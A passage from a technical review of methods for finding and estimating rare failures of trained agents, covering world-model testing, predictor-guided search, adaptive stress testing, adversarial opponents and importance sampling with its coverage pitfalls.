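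DreamTest's failures were also more varied in most comparisons. The researchers grouped failed trials by how they unfolded, such as the path the car took, and tried every number of groups from 2 to 40. When DreamTest picked from a random sample, its failures covered more groups than any other method's at almost every one of these settings.

### When imagining the trial helps

To test whether the imagined trials caused the gain, Xu and colleagues kept the trained world model but ran no imagined trials. Instead, a simple classifier scored each situation from the model's internal description of the initial condition. The area fell from 0.393 to 0.177 on DonkeyCar and from 0.156 to 0.121 on Parking, but barely changed on Humanoid, from 0.210 to 0.205. A humanoid's starting pose and joint speeds probably largely determine whether it falls, while whether a car crashes depends on a long series of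 decisions along the road. A world model may therefore add little to tests like DeepMind's, which vary only the humanoid's starting pose.

The imagined trials don't need to be accurate in every detail. On DonkeyCar, the imagined car sometimes keeps driving after the point where the real one crashes. This pushes the scores towards zero but can leave their order unchanged, much as an error in h can. DreamTest also trains its model on a higher proportion of failures than actually occurs, so its scores are not true probabilities. Xu and colleagues use them only for ranking.

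The full DreamTest method uses ten world models, each of which takes about 20 minutes to train for Parking and an hour for DonkeyCar. For Parking, that adds up to about 200 minutes. The final Parking agent fails in about 1.4% of trials, so if each trial takes one minute, random testing would find a first failure in a little over an hour. DreamTest therefore saves time on Parking only if the tester wants many failures, since random testing would need about 1,000 trials, or 17 hours, to find 14 or 15.

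### Do old failures still count?

A failure in the log shows how the agent performed at the time, so the label is out of date if the agent has since learned to handle that situation. Earlier studies in this line, including INDAGO's, measured their classifiers' accuracy against the logged labels. Xu and colleagues instead reran the final agent on most of the logged situations.

| | Parking | Humanoid | DonkeyCar |
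|---|---|---|---|
| Situations run again | 4,547 | 10,658 | 5,162 |
| Labels that changed | 91 (2.0%) | 845 (7.9%) | 518 (10.0%) |
| Recorded failures that now passed | 71 | 439 | 227 |
| Recorded passes that now failed | 20 | 406 | 291 |
| Failure rate in the log and when run again | 2.6%, then 1.4% | 7.0%, then 6.6% | 11.5%, then 12.8% |

The percentages of changed labels look small because most situations passed both times, but labels changed much more often among the failures. The logged failure rates imply that about 60% of the situations logged as failures on Parking and Humanoid, and nearly 40% of those on DonkeyCar, passed in the new runs. On Humanoid, more than half of the failures in the new runs came from situations logged as passes.

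However, a label can change by chance even if the agent has not changed. If a situation has a 30% chance of failure, two trials of the same agent will disagree 42% of the time. When chance is the only cause, changes in the two directions should roughly balance, as they do on Humanoid, where there were 439 in one direction and 406 in the other. If the risky poses there each fail a little over 40% of the time, chance alone would produce about that many changes.

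In Parking, by contrast, more than three times as many labels changed from failure to pass as from pass to failure, which is far too lopsided to be this kind of chance. Biagiola and Tonella also treated the Parking simulator as deterministic, so luck in the new runs can explain little of the difference. Either the agent had improved or the noise in its training had caused some of the original failures. On DonkeyCar, more labels changed from pass to failure than from failure to pass, so the final agent was apparently no safer than the versions in the log. Xu and colleagues ran each situation only once and acknowledge that single runs give noisy labels. Running each situation ten times, as Biagiola and Tonella did when checking their Humanoid and Driving failures, would separate bad luck from a real change.

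The continuation approach depends more on whether a predictor trained on the old labels can still rank the new failures above the successes. One measure is the chance that it scores a random failure above a random success, which would be 50% for random guessing. For DreamTest, this chance was 83% on Parking with the old labels and 82% with the new ones, and it barely changed on the other two tasks. DreamTest also still had a larger area under the precision-recall curve than its best rival, at 0.120 against 0.061 on Parking, although its lead on Humanoid was again not significant. So even where the final agent no longer failed in most of the situations recorded as failures, those records still helped identify the kinds of situation that were hard for it.

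That is good support for the assumption, but it comes from agents that fail often. The Parking agent fails about once in 70 trials, roughly 1,500 times as often as DeepMind's median humanoid, and the DonkeyCar agent fails about once in eight. The check is also impractical for a very reliable agent. DeepMind's humanoid would probably complete all 10,658 of the Humanoid runs without a fall, leaving no failures to compare with the predictions. The tester instead has to judge the predictor by using it to look for failures.

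## How are predictions turned into a search for failures?

Once a tester has a failure predictor f, they must choose which initial conditions to try. The best choice would be easy to work out if the tester knew f*, the true probability of failure from each initial condition. No tester knows f* exactly, but the gain in this ideal case is an upper limit on what any real search can achieve.

### The fastest possible search

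Let M be the highest value of f*(x), which is the chance of failure from the single worst start. Uesato and colleagues state that the fastest search runs the agent from that start again and again until it fails. They leave the proof to the reader, but it is short:

1. Whichever start the tester picks, the trial fails with probability at most M. The chance that the first t trials all succeed is therefore at least (1 − M)^t.
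2. The tester runs trial t + 1 only if the first t trials all succeeded. The average number of trials is therefore the sum of those chances over t = 0, 1, 2 and so on.
3. That sum is at least 1 + (1 − M) + (1 − M)² + …, which equals 1/M.

A tester who always repeats the worst start takes exactly 1/M trials on average, so no other search can be faster. The proof assumes that Z, the randomness the tester doesn't control, is independent across trials.

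Random testing takes 1/p trials on average, so choosing starts well can speed up the search by a factor of at most

(1/p) ÷ (1/M) = M/p

Since M can't exceed 1, the gain can't exceed 1/p. If a policy fails in 30% of trials, random testing finds a failure after 3.3 trials on average, and even a perfect search needs one trial, so the gain is at most about threefold and saves about two trials. DeepMind's median humanoid falls once in 110,000 trials, so the maximum gain is 110,000 if some pose always leads to a fall, and 5,500 if the worst pose leads to a fall only one time in 20.

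The gain also depends on how unevenly the failures are spread. If a motor cuts out at random once in 110,000 trials, whatever the starting pose, then M equals p and choosing poses carefully won't reveal the fault any sooner.

Repeating one start is the best strategy only for finding a first failure. It will probably keep producing the same failure, so a tester who wants varied failures, as Bartlett and colleagues did, also has to reward variety.

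### Searching with an imperfect predictor

Uesato and colleagues point out two problems with simply repeating trials from the start where a real predictor gives the highest chance of failure. That start may be hard to find, and the agent may not be likely to fail there. Choosing the highest of millions of scores also tends to select the predictor's overestimates. If the agent never fails from the chosen start, the search never ends.

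They therefore use a simple algorithm that keeps changing the start:

1. Draw n initial conditions from the operating distribution, P_X.
2. Score each one with the predictor.
3. Run the agent once from the start with the highest score.
4. If the agent succeeds, discard the whole batch and return to step 1.

When n is 1, this is random testing. As n grows, the algorithm gets closer to always testing the start with the highest score, so it relies more on the predictor being right.

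Drawing a fresh batch of situations each time protects the search against small mistakes by the predictor. The humanoid's starting poses came from a pool of 60 million, so if the predictor wrongly gave its highest score to one harmless pose, that pose would appear in only one in 6,000 batches of 10,000.

Larger mistakes slow the search more. Suppose the highest-scoring poses are harmless and make up one ten-thousandth of P_X. About 63% of batches of 10,000 will contain at least one of them, which wastes the trial, so the search takes about 2.7 times as long. With batches of 100,000, nearly every trial is wasted and the search takes about 22,000 times as long.

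### DeepMind's driving and humanoid tests

Uesato and colleagues tested the algorithm only in simulation, on five driving agents in the car racing simulator TORCS and five humanoid agents in MuJoCo. They wanted failures to be rare, so they first made the agents more reliable. Training the driving agents on sharper bends cut their failure probability about 20-fold, and giving the humanoids demonstrations from another agent cut theirs about fourfold.

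For each agent, the researchers ran 5 million random trials and 20,000 trials chosen by the algorithm, then calculated the average number of trials per failure. The table gives the median across the five agents, with the lowest and highest in brackets.

| Method | Driving | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|
| Random testing | 1,000 (200 to 2,700) | 110,000 (60,000 to 180,000) |
| Best of n, with n = 1,000 for driving and 10,000 for the humanoid | 5 (3 to 11) | 33 (19 to 56) |
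| The same, with n ten times smaller | 23 (4 to 61) | 173 (57 to 220) |
| The same, with n ten times larger | 3 (2 to 6) | 11 (7 to 25) |

With the original values of n, the search needed 198 times fewer trials than random testing for the median driving agent and 3,100 times fewer for the median humanoid agent. The smallest gains were 65-fold for driving and 2,100-fold for the humanoid. The humanoid gains were larger partly because humanoid failures were rarer, which left more room for improvement.

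The predictor did not have to be very accurate to achieve this. The typical humanoid fell in only about one of every 33 trials that the algorithm chose.

Uesato and colleagues did not tune n, because a tester looking for one failure on a fixed budget cannot try several values. A larger n would have worked better in both tasks, though each increase helped less than the one before. For the humanoid, raising the batch size from 1,000 to 10,000 poses cut the median number of trials about fivefold, and raising it to 100,000 cut it by another factor of three. Even the smallest batches beat random testing by a factor of several hundred.

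The savings in time were smaller than the savings in trials. For the median driving agent, random testing would take 2.7 hours to find a crash. The search took 1.1 minutes after 5 minutes of training the predictor, so the whole process was 27 times faster. For the humanoid, it was 61 times faster.

Scoring the poses also took time. The humanoid search took 6 minutes for 33 trials, or about 11 seconds each, whereas a random trial took about 2.5 seconds, so scoring 10,000 poses probably took around 8 seconds. At that rate, scoring 100,000 would take well over a minute, and the search with the larger n would take longer overall in simulation even though it needed only a third as many trials.

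On a physical robot, however, where a trial takes a minute, the larger n would slightly reduce the total time and cut the number of robot trials by two-thirds. Even with the original n, training the predictor and running 33 trials would take less than two hours, compared with 76 days for random testing. These estimates assume that the predictor would work as well on a real robot as in simulation, which the simulated tests cannot show.

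### Replaying old failures

A tester can also search without a predictor by replaying failures from the training log. Uesato and colleagues began with failures by the copy of the humanoid with the least random noise in its actions, taking the most recent first, then moved on to noisier copies. Replaying the latest failures first, regardless of noise, worked slightly worse.

Replay takes almost no work to set up, because the training log already contains the list of situations to replay. For the median humanoid, replay found a fall after about 10,000 trials, which was 11 times faster than random testing but about 300 times slower than the search with a predictor.

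The main weakness of replay is that training may have fixed every failure on the list while leaving the agent prone to others. Replay found no failures for the cars or for one humanoid, so the tester had to use random testing instead. The slowest replay search took 220,000 trials, more than random testing needed for any of the five humanoids.

A tester can reasonably try replay first, since it occasionally works very well, as it did on INDAGO's Parking task. But if none of the replayed starts causes a failure, the tester learns only that the agent can now handle those particular starts.

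### Searches that need a graded score

Many established search methods learn from the agent being tested instead of from its weaker predecessors. To do this, they usually need a score for how close each trial came to failure, such as the smallest distance between a car and a wall.

In the cross-entropy method, for example, the tester runs a batch of trials from random starting conditions, keeps the 10% that came closest to failing, and changes the sampling distribution to produce more starting conditions like theirs. After several rounds, most of the starting conditions are dangerous, even if nothing failed in the first batch.

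This method doesn't work when each trial yields only a pass or fail. If the humanoid falls once in 110,000 trials, a batch of 1,000 has a 99% chance of containing no falls. Every trial in such a batch has the same score, so the choice of the "worst" tenth is arbitrary. Uesato and colleagues estimate that the method would need far more than 300,000 trials of the final humanoid to learn where to look, by which time random testing would probably have found a fall.

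Bayesian optimisation has the same problem. It fits a statistical model to the results so far, which gives every untried start a predicted score and a margin of uncertainty. It then tries a start that looks either dangerous or uncertain. Xu and colleagues describe SAMOTA, a related tool for testing driving systems that uses several such models to decide which tests to run in full simulation. But if every trial so far has passed, the predicted scores are all alike. Bayesian optimisation can then choose starts only by their uncertainty, which spreads the trials widely instead of concentrating them.

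*WMAttack* (Guo, Fu and colleagues, 2026) searches for small changes to an agent's camera images that make it perform badly in simulated games and control tasks. It gives each attack a graded score, based mainly on how much reward the agent loses, so even an attack that does only slight damage helps to guide the next attempt. Preliminary runs that use little compute pick out promising attacks, which are then tested more thoroughly. On Atari games, the attacks it found reduced the agents' reward by about twice as much as those found by a baseline search. The method tampers with the agent's inputs, a form of adversarial testing that Uesato and colleagues rule out.

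A failure predictor is trained only on passes and failures, but it outputs a probability of failure. This supplies the needed graded score, since it can rank any two starts. The tester could instead grade the humanoid's trials directly, for example by how low its head dropped, but this would help only if the poses that cause near-falls are similar to those that cause falls.

### Adaptive stress testing

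In the searches described so far, the tester sets only the initial condition of each trial. Adaptive stress testing lets an adversary intervene throughout a simulated trial, for example by changing the wind or moving other vehicles. The adversary is a reinforcement learning agent rewarded for making the system fail.

*Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, 2018) applied this to prototypes of ACAS X, a system that warns pilots of an approaching aircraft and tells them to climb or descend. A failure was a near collision, in which two aircraft came within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically. The adversary controlled how the pilots flew when they were not following the system's instructions.

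If the adversary could make the pilots do anything at all, it would find plenty of useless failures, such as a pilot deliberately diving at another aircraft. Lee and colleagues therefore looked for the most likely sequence of events that ends in a failure. Their adversary receives:

- at each step, log p(x | s), where x is now the disturbance it chooses, s is the current situation and p is how likely that disturbance is;
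- at the end, a fixed bonus if the aircraft nearly collided, or a penalty of −d if they did not, where d is the closest distance between them.

Adding the logarithms is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities, so an unlikely sequence of manoeuvres receives a lower reward. If the bonus is large enough, the adversary increases its reward most by finding a near collision, and then by finding a more likely near collision.

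The penalty is the graded score. If a near miss and an uneventful flight had the same penalty, they would differ only in probability, which would favour ordinary flying. Nothing would then guide the adversary towards a collision until it found one by chance.

Lee and colleagues used Monte Carlo tree search, which tries many sequences of disturbances and returns more often to those that have scored well. ACAS X came as a compiled program whose internal state they could not read or restore, so they controlled the seeds of the simulator's random number generator instead. The same seeds always reproduce the same flight, so the search could return to a promising moment by replaying the seeds that led to it.

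The search found near collisions in 18 of 100 two-aircraft encounters and 25 of 100 three-aircraft encounters. Random simulation found none in the two-aircraft encounters with the same computing time. The encounters began in positions likely to lead to a near collision, and the adversary then made them more dangerous, so these figures are not failure rates.

Many of the failures would be very rare in practice, such as a pilot suddenly climbing towards another aircraft as it passed. Others were more useful to developers. In some three-aircraft encounters, the system told all three to climb at the same rate, so they drew closer horizontally without gaining vertical separation. The developers already knew about this problem and were working on it.

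The team also searched for encounters that one system handled and another did not. Starting from 2,700 encounters, they found 28 flights in which only ACAS X allowed a near collision and 39 in which only the older system, TCAS, did. This fits with ordinary simulations, in which ACAS X was safer overall.

Later researchers applied the method to other systems. *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) replaced the tree search with deep reinforcement learning, which found failures that were more likely to occur and took less effort to find them. In *Adaptive Stress Testing of Trajectory Predictions in Flight Management Systems* (2020), Moss, Lee and colleagues adapted the method to software that can be scored only at the end of a run, and found more failures than their baseline methods.

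Adaptive stress testing can find failures that a search over starting conditions would miss, because it controls events that would otherwise be part of Z. It needs a simulator, since nobody can control every gust of wind or every move by another pilot in a real trial. If no near collision turns up, the tester can't tell whether none was possible or the search missed one.

### Opponents trained to win

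In a game, the adversary can be the other player. In *Adversarial Policies* (2019), Gleave, Dennis and colleagues froze the policies of simulated robots that had learned to play simple contests, then trained new opponents to beat them. The opponents received a positive reward for winning and a negative one for losing or drawing, with no partial credit for coming close.

In one contest, a humanoid runner has to get past a blocker. An ordinary trained blocker won 47% of the games, while the new opponent won 86% without standing up. It fell to the ground in a contorted position, and the sight of it caused the runner to make mistakes. Unfamiliarity alone doesn't explain this, because blockers that moved at random or lay still won less than 1% of the time.

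Training the new opponents took 20 million steps, less than 3% of the steps used to train the original policies. The opponents could learn from wins and losses alone because the original policies were much easier to beat than DeepMind's humanoid was to topple. When Gleave and colleagues trained the runner further against the new blocker, it learned to cope. But repeating the process produced another opponent that won by physically getting in the way.

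The same approach works against policies that are far better than any human. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained an opponent that won more than 97% of its games against KataGo, a program that plays the board game Go. Although not a strong player, the opponent won by provoking serious blunders, mainly by leading KataGo to build a large ring of stones that it wrongly treated as safe. The same attack beat other superhuman Go programs without further training, and human experts learned to use it unaided. It still worked after KataGo had trained specifically against it.

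Such positions rarely occur in games between people, so random testing against ordinary opponents would probably miss the weakness. For the same reason, KataGo's 97% loss rate is a poor measure of how often it blunders in normal play. The result matters most where somebody has a reason to find and exploit the weakness.

### Spending a fixed number of trials

A tester with a limited number of trials may want to find as many serious failures as possible rather than stop at the first. Maji and Ghose Chowdhury (2026), in *Risk-Aware Adaptive Evaluation*, studied this with 70 test scenarios for an airline customer service agent that ran on GPT-4o, a language model from 2024. They scored each scenario from 1 to 5 by how much a failure would matter, with simple information requests at the bottom and irreversible actions at the top.

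The search uses Thompson sampling, which keeps a range of plausible failure rates for each scenario. Before every trial, it draws one rate at random from each range, multiplies it by the scenario's severity score and runs the scenario with the highest result. Scenarios that frequently fail tend to be chosen again, while untried ones are sometimes chosen because their ranges are wide. The full version also uses features of each scenario, such as whether it involves a payment, to estimate the failure rates of untried scenarios.

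Maji and Ghose Chowdhury tested the method by replaying 824 recorded trials. With 50 trials, it found 86% of the severity-weighted failures that a tester with perfect foresight could have found, while spreading the trials evenly across scenarios found 25%. A simpler rule, which usually picks the scenario with the highest observed failure rate multiplied by severity, found 82%, so most of the gain did not require the more elaborate method. With 700 trials, even spreading found 81%, and all the adaptive methods found nearly everything.

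The severity scores account for much of the difference. If every failure counts equally, the reported figures work out to about 44 failures in 50 trials for Thompson sampling and 22 for even spreading. That twofold gain is close to the maximum possible when 22 of 50 ordinary trials already fail. Many of the 44 were repeat failures in the same scenarios, so there are fewer than 44 separate problems to fix.

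This kind of sampling can learn from pass-or-fail results alone because the airline agent fails often. If the 70 scenarios were starting poses for DeepMind's humanoid, 50 trials would almost certainly all succeed, and there would be no failures to guide the choice of the next trial.

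## Can tests aimed at hard situations still give an unbiased failure rate?

Failures are much more common in trials chosen by a good adversarial search than in ordinary ones. The median humanoid fell in about one of every 33 trials that DeepMind's search chose, but it falls only once in 110,000 trials from ordinary starts. Treating the search result as the ordinary failure rate would overstate the risk of a fall more than 3,000-fold.

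Importance sampling corrects the bias that comes from testing some situations more often than they occur in use. The tester weights each result by the situation's probability in use divided by its probability in testing.

### How the weights remove the bias

Suppose hard poses make up 1% of the operating distribution, P_X, but the tester uses them in half of the trials. Hard poses appear 50 times as often in the trials as in operation, so a fall from one should count as a fiftieth of a fall. Easy poses make up 99% of the operating distribution and the other half of the trials, so a fall from one should count as 1.98 falls.

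In general, the tester draws each initial condition x from a distribution Q of their own choosing and gives it the weight

W = P_X(x) / Q(x)

If C is 1 for a failure and 0 for a success, the estimate of the failure probability after n trials is

P̂ = (W₁C₁ + W₂C₂ + … + WₙCₙ) / n

To see that this is right on average, take one trial. The tester draws x with probability Q(x), the agent fails from there with probability f*(x), and a failure adds W. The average result is therefore

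sum over x of Q(x) × [P_X(x) / Q(x)] × f*(x) = sum over x of P_X(x) f*(x) = p

Q cancels out, so the estimate is unbiased, meaning that its average over many repeats of the whole test would approach p. This holds even if the predictor behind Q is poor, as long as Q gives every situation from which the agent could fail some chance of being tested. A tester who runs only the hard poses breaks this condition and misses every failure from the easy ones.

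Being right on average is a weak promise, since a single test can still land far from p. The predictor's quality determines how far.

### The square-root rule

The usual measure of that scatter is the variance, the average squared distance between the estimate and p. For n independent trials, it is 1/n times the variance of a single weighted result, which is the average of (WC)² minus p². Because C is either 0 or 1, C² equals C, and the average of (WC)² is

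S = sum over x of P_X(x)² f*(x) / Q(x)

The tester's choice of Q affects the variance only through S. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives the smallest possible value. It states that (sum of ab)² is at most (sum of a²) × (sum of b²), with equality when a is proportional to b. Let a be P_X(x)√f*(x)/√Q(x) and let b be √Q(x). The sum of a² is then S, and the sum of b² is 1 because Q is a probability distribution, so

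S ≥ (sum over x of P_X(x)√f*(x))²

with equality when Q(x) is proportional to √f*(x) × P_X(x). This is the best sampling rule. If one pose is 100 times as likely as another to cause a fall, the tester should oversample it by a factor of only ten.

The square root appears because the outcome of a trial is partly random. A pass-or-fail result with a small failure chance f has a standard deviation of about √f, so the rule gives each situation trials in proportion to how unpredictable its outcome is.

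If every situation has some chance of failing, sampling in proportion to f* itself gives the same variance as random testing, even with a perfect predictor. Q(x) is then f*(x)P_X(x)/p, and S is p times the share of P_X from which failure is possible. That share is 1 here, so S equals p and the variance is p − p².

When outcomes are certain, f*(x) is always 0 or 1, so it equals its square root. Both rules then pick only situations that fail. The share of situations from which failure is possible is p, so S is p² and the variance is zero. One trial would give p exactly, although a tester who could set up such a test would already know p.

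Statisticians derived the best sampling distribution for deterministic outcomes in the 1950s but the one for random outcomes only recently, according to *Cross-Entropy Based Importance Sampling for Stochastic Simulation Models* (Cao and Choe, 2018). Uesato and colleagues prove the square-root rule for pass-or-fail results and call other random outcomes an open question, but Chen and Choe (2017) had already covered those in *Importance Sampling and its Optimality for Stochastic Simulation Models*, while studying the reliability of wind turbines. Chen and Choe's version replaces f*(x) with the average squared loss from x, so a tester can use it to measure expected repair costs as well as the number of failures.

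### Accepting and rejecting situations

The tester doesn't know f*, so the predictor f takes its place. Uesato and colleagues then turn the rule into a list of trials as follows:

1. Draw an initial condition x from P_X.
2. Accept it with probability √f(x). Otherwise discard it and draw again.
3. Run the agent once from the accepted x. If it fails, add 1/√f(x) to a running total.
4. After the last trial, divide the total by the number of trials.
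5. Multiply the result by the average of √f over a large fresh sample from P_X.

The chance of drawing x and then accepting it is P_X(x)√f(x), so the accepted situations follow the square-root rule. Step 5 gives the constant that turns 1/√f(x) into the proper weight. This step uses only predictions, so the fresh sample can be as large as the tester likes.

The predictor must never output exactly zero, because the procedure would then never try that situation.

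Chen and Choe have no log of earlier failures to learn from, so they use the first part of the trial budget to fit a predictor. If their model has the right form, the best number of trials for this stage grows as n^(2/3), where n is the total number of trials. A test with 1,000 times as many trials should therefore use only 100 times as many to fit the predictor. DeepMind's continuation approach fits its predictor to the training log instead, so this stage uses none of the trial budget.

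### An example with two groups

Suppose hard situations make up 1% of use and fail 9% of the time, while the remaining 99% fail once in 10,000. The true failure probability is

0.01 × 0.09 + 0.99 × 0.0001 ≈ 0.0010

The square roots of the two failure rates are 0.3 and 0.01. Multiplying each by how often its group occurs gives 0.0030 and 0.0099, so the hard group should get 0.0030/0.0129 of the trials, or about 23%. The table compares the rules over 1,000 trials, assuming a perfect predictor.

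| | Random testing | In proportion to √f* | In proportion to f* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trials on the hard group | 10 | 233 | 901 |
| Failures expected | 1 | 21 | 81 |
| Weight of a hard failure | 1 | 0.043 | 0.011 |
| Weight of an easy failure | 1 | 1.29 | 10 |
| Standard error of the estimate | 0.0010 | 0.0004 | 0.0010 |

The square-root rule cuts the variance about sixfold, so random testing would need about 6,000 trials to match the precision of 1,000 trials chosen by the rule. The accept-or-reject procedure keeps one draw in 78, so choosing those 1,000 trials would take about 78,000 predictions, or about 40 seconds at half a millisecond each.

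The rule in the last column finds almost four times as many failures as the square-root rule, but its standard error is more than twice as large. The easy group supplies a tenth of all real failures, but this rule gives it only 99 trials. About one test in 100 will include an easy failure, and that failure adds 0.01 to the estimate, ten times the true value of p.

However, the last column may be better for some testers than its variance suggests. In the other 99 tests out of 100, the estimate is close to 0.0009, only 10% too low. Random testing has the same variance but gives an estimate of zero 37% of the time. Someone who needs only the rough size of p might reasonably prefer the last column, as long as the predictor is right about the easy group.

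A tester looking for a first failure would run only hard situations and would need 11 trials on average to find it. Those trials give no information about the easy group, so they can't be reweighted to estimate p. Estimating a failure rate therefore requires different trials from finding a first failure, even with the same predictor.

### What DeepMind measured

Uesato and colleagues tried the estimator on their simulated cars and humanoids. As with random testing, the goal was an estimate within a factor of three of the true failure probability 95% of the time. The table shows how many trials each method needed.

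| | Random testing | Guided by the predictor | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving | 11,000 | 750 | about 14-fold |
| Humanoid | 510,000 | 15,000 | 34-fold |

The guided estimator also did much better when the target was stricter or looser than a factor of three. At a minute per trial, testing the humanoid with it would take about ten days of nonstop running instead of almost a year.

These gains are much smaller than those from searching, where the predictor cut the number of humanoid trials about 3,100-fold. A search succeeds if the predictor identifies one group of dangerous poses, but an estimate also has to account for falls from poses that look fairly safe, which takes many more trials.

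For the same reason, these results are better evidence about the predictor than the search results were. If the predictor had given very low scores to an important group of failures, those failures would have appeared rarely and with very large weights, and the estimates would have varied widely. Uesato and colleagues conclude that the predictor covered the possible failures well. They could check this against the true p, which their millions of random trials had measured to within about 5% for driving and 20% for the humanoid. Someone testing a physical robot would not have this reference value.

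### Choosing the safest of 50 agents

The team also used the estimator to choose among 50 versions of the humanoid agent, saved at regular intervals during training. Random testing left 36 of them tied at zero failures and hadn't identified the best versions after 500,000 trials.

The guided estimator soon made the weaker versions fail, and the version selected with it was more than three times as reliable as the one selected by random testing. The real advantage may be larger, because the team scored the selections by running 160,000 random trials on each version and counted the two versions that never fell as having fallen once.

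Choosing between agents is easier than certifying one, because the estimates only have to rank the agents correctly. But picking the lowest of 50 estimated failure rates favours agents that were lucky in testing and agents whose failures the predictor misses, so the chosen agent's estimate will tend to be too low. Fresh trials would correct for the luck but not for the missed failures.

### When the predictor overlooks a group of failures

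Suppose the policy in the example also fails half the time in a further 0.1% of situations, but the predictor rates these as easy, with a failure probability of one in 10,000. The true overall failure probability is now about 0.0015, and a third of all failures come from these situations.

The tester still applies the square-root rule to the predictor's scores. In 1,000 trials, the overlooked group comes up 0.78 times on average, and the agent survives half of those trials. About 63% of evaluations therefore contain no failure outside the hard group and give an estimated failure rate of roughly 0.0009.

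The tester has no reason to doubt that figure. It is based on about 21 failures and has an apparent standard error of 0.0002, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 0.0005 to 0.0013, but the true value lies outside that interval. The real standard error is about 0.0009, which the tester can't discover without seeing the overlooked failures.

The estimator is still unbiased because high estimates from some evaluations exactly balance the low ones from others. About 29% of evaluations include one failure from outside the hard group and give an estimate of around 0.0022, and the remaining 8% include more than one and give at least 0.0035. This balance doesn't help a developer who runs only one evaluation.

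Random testing would not solve this problem. It would reach the overlooked group only slightly more often than the guided test, once in 1,000 trials on average, and its variance would be almost twice as large. The guided test is still more accurate, but it appears more accurate than it is, whereas a random test with one or two failures is visibly uncertain.

### Why the standard error gives no warning

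Arief, Huang and colleagues (2020) prove in *Deep Probabilistic Accelerated Evaluation* that the problem can be far worse when the tester almost never samples from the missing region. In their example, a number X follows the standard bell curve, centred on 0, and the system fails if X is very high or very low. The tester knows only about the high failures and samples from a bell curve centred on them.

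Suppose the system fails when X is above 3 or below −2. X exceeds 3 with probability 0.00135 and falls below −2 with probability 0.023, but the tester doesn't know about the failures below −2. A sampler centred on 3 produces a value below −2 about once in 3.5 million draws. Any test of reasonable length will therefore give an estimate of about 0.00135 with a small standard error, although the true failure rate is 18 times higher.

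The standard error is computed from the same weighted results as the estimate, so it cannot reflect a heavy weight that has not yet appeared. *The sample size required in importance sampling* (2015) shows that a small measured variance is necessary for a reliable estimate but not sufficient. *Logarithmic Accuracy in Importance Sampling via Large Deviations* (Choi and Glynn, 2025) covers events that depend on a sum of many random quantities. It proves that with a poorly aimed sampler and too few trials, the estimate settles on the probability of a smaller event contained in the real one. In the example with two groups and an overlooked third, the smaller event would be "the agent fails from a situation the predictor rates as hard".

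Finding more failures doesn't show that the problem has gone away. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026), which applies importance sampling to language models, calls this problem under-coverage and notes that the estimate can collapse even as the sampler produces more of the rare events. It can also affect samplers that adapt during the test. *Safe cross-entropy-based importance sampling for rare event simulations* (2025) includes a test problem with three separate failure regions, in which an existing adaptive method lost track of the third and gave a biased estimate. The paper's remedy is to sample very unlikely cases more often, which makes finding the third region more likely but doesn't guarantee it.

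### The defences and their gaps

Uesato and colleagues acknowledge that if the predictor underestimates the risk of failure in some situations, the estimated failure probability will often be too low when trials are limited. They offer several defences.

One option is to replace the square root with an adjustable exponent α, so that the tester samples situations in proportion to f^α. They suggest that a lower α may work better if the predictor's scores are too low, and a higher one if they are too high. The table shows the example with four values of α. The middle columns show how many times smaller the variance is than under random testing.

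| Exponent α | Gain if the predictor is right | Gain with the overlooked group | Chance that 1,000 trials show no failure from that group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (random testing) | 1 | 1 | 61% |
| 1/4 | 3.6 | 1.9 | 62% |
| 1/2 | 6.0 | 1.8 | 68% |
| 1 | 1.0 | 0.25 | 95% |

A high exponent makes the estimate much less reliable when the predictor is wrong. With α at 1, the variance is four times that of random testing, and nearly every evaluation misses the overlooked group. Reducing α below 1/2 barely helps, because the predictor gives the overlooked situations the same score as the easy ones, and situations with equal scores are equally likely to be tested whatever the exponent. 1,000 trials are too few even without guidance from the predictor.

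Another defence is that the predictor tends to overestimate the risk of failure, since it learned from weaker agents. This helps only if it raises the lowest scores relative to the rest, because multiplying every score by the same number leaves the choice of trials unchanged. DeepMind's humanoid classifier raises the scores of unfamiliar poses in this way, but it cannot do so for a pose that has become dangerous for the final agent even though it closely resembles many logged successes.

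The tester can also run random testing alongside the guided test. If the random trials produce several failures, the tester uses their result, and otherwise uses the result of the guided test. This takes at most twice as many trials as random testing alone, which limits the harm from a predictor that makes evaluation slower.

Switching between the random and guided estimates does little about overlooked failures. In the example, 1,000 random trials produce 1.5 failures on average. If the tester requires at least three failures to use the random result, they fall back on the guided estimate 81% of the time, and that estimate is too low in 63% of cases. The switch also introduces a bias, because the tester uses the random result only when it is high. The combined estimate is about 25% too high on average, though overestimating the failure rate is safer than underestimating it.

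Uesato and colleagues also argue that when random testing is unlikely to find any failure within the budget, a guided test is a large improvement even if its predictor is imperfect. This argument is convincing for a developer deciding how to use 15,000 trials, but it doesn't justify telling a regulator that the resulting confidence interval contains the true failure rate.

### Blending guided and random trials

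Li, Zrnic and Candès (2025), in *Robust Sampling for Active Statistical Inference*, try to make guided estimates safe even with a poor predictor. They start from a different estimator, which averages a model's predictions over all the cases, then uses the cases with known outcomes to correct the predictions. It works best when the probability of choosing a case to test is proportional to the square root of the model's expected squared error on that case. For a perfect predictor of rare failures, this is almost the same as sampling in proportion to √f*.

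They then blend guided sampling with uniform sampling in the proportions that minimise the estimated variance. With enough data, the blend is never worse than either method alone. They tested it on social science data, including a survey about approval of a presidential candidate. With a poorly trained model, guided sampling was less accurate than uniform sampling on that survey, but the blend was more accurate than both.

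Approval is common in a survey, so the model's errors soon show up. To find the right blend for a reliable robot, the tester would need to know where the predictor is wrong, but the tester gets no evidence of an overlooked group of failures until one of them happens. Li and colleagues allow for badly estimated errors by planning for the worst case within a limit, which the tester still has to choose.

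A simpler method is to draw a fixed share s of the trials from the guided distribution and the rest from P_X, so that no weight can exceed 1/(1 − s). *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) uses such a blend to measure rare errors by language models. Drawing half of the trials from P_X keeps every weight at or below 2, which rules out the extreme weights in the bell-curve example. It would change little in the example with the overlooked group, because the largest weight there is already only 1.29 and the problem is that the group comes up, on average, less than once in the whole test.

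### A bound that holds for any predictor

Capping the weights makes a formal guarantee possible. Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets*, prove that, with probability at least 1 − β, the true failure probability is no higher than

P̂ + √(2V ln(2/β)/n) + 7 W_max ln(2/β) / (3(n − 1))

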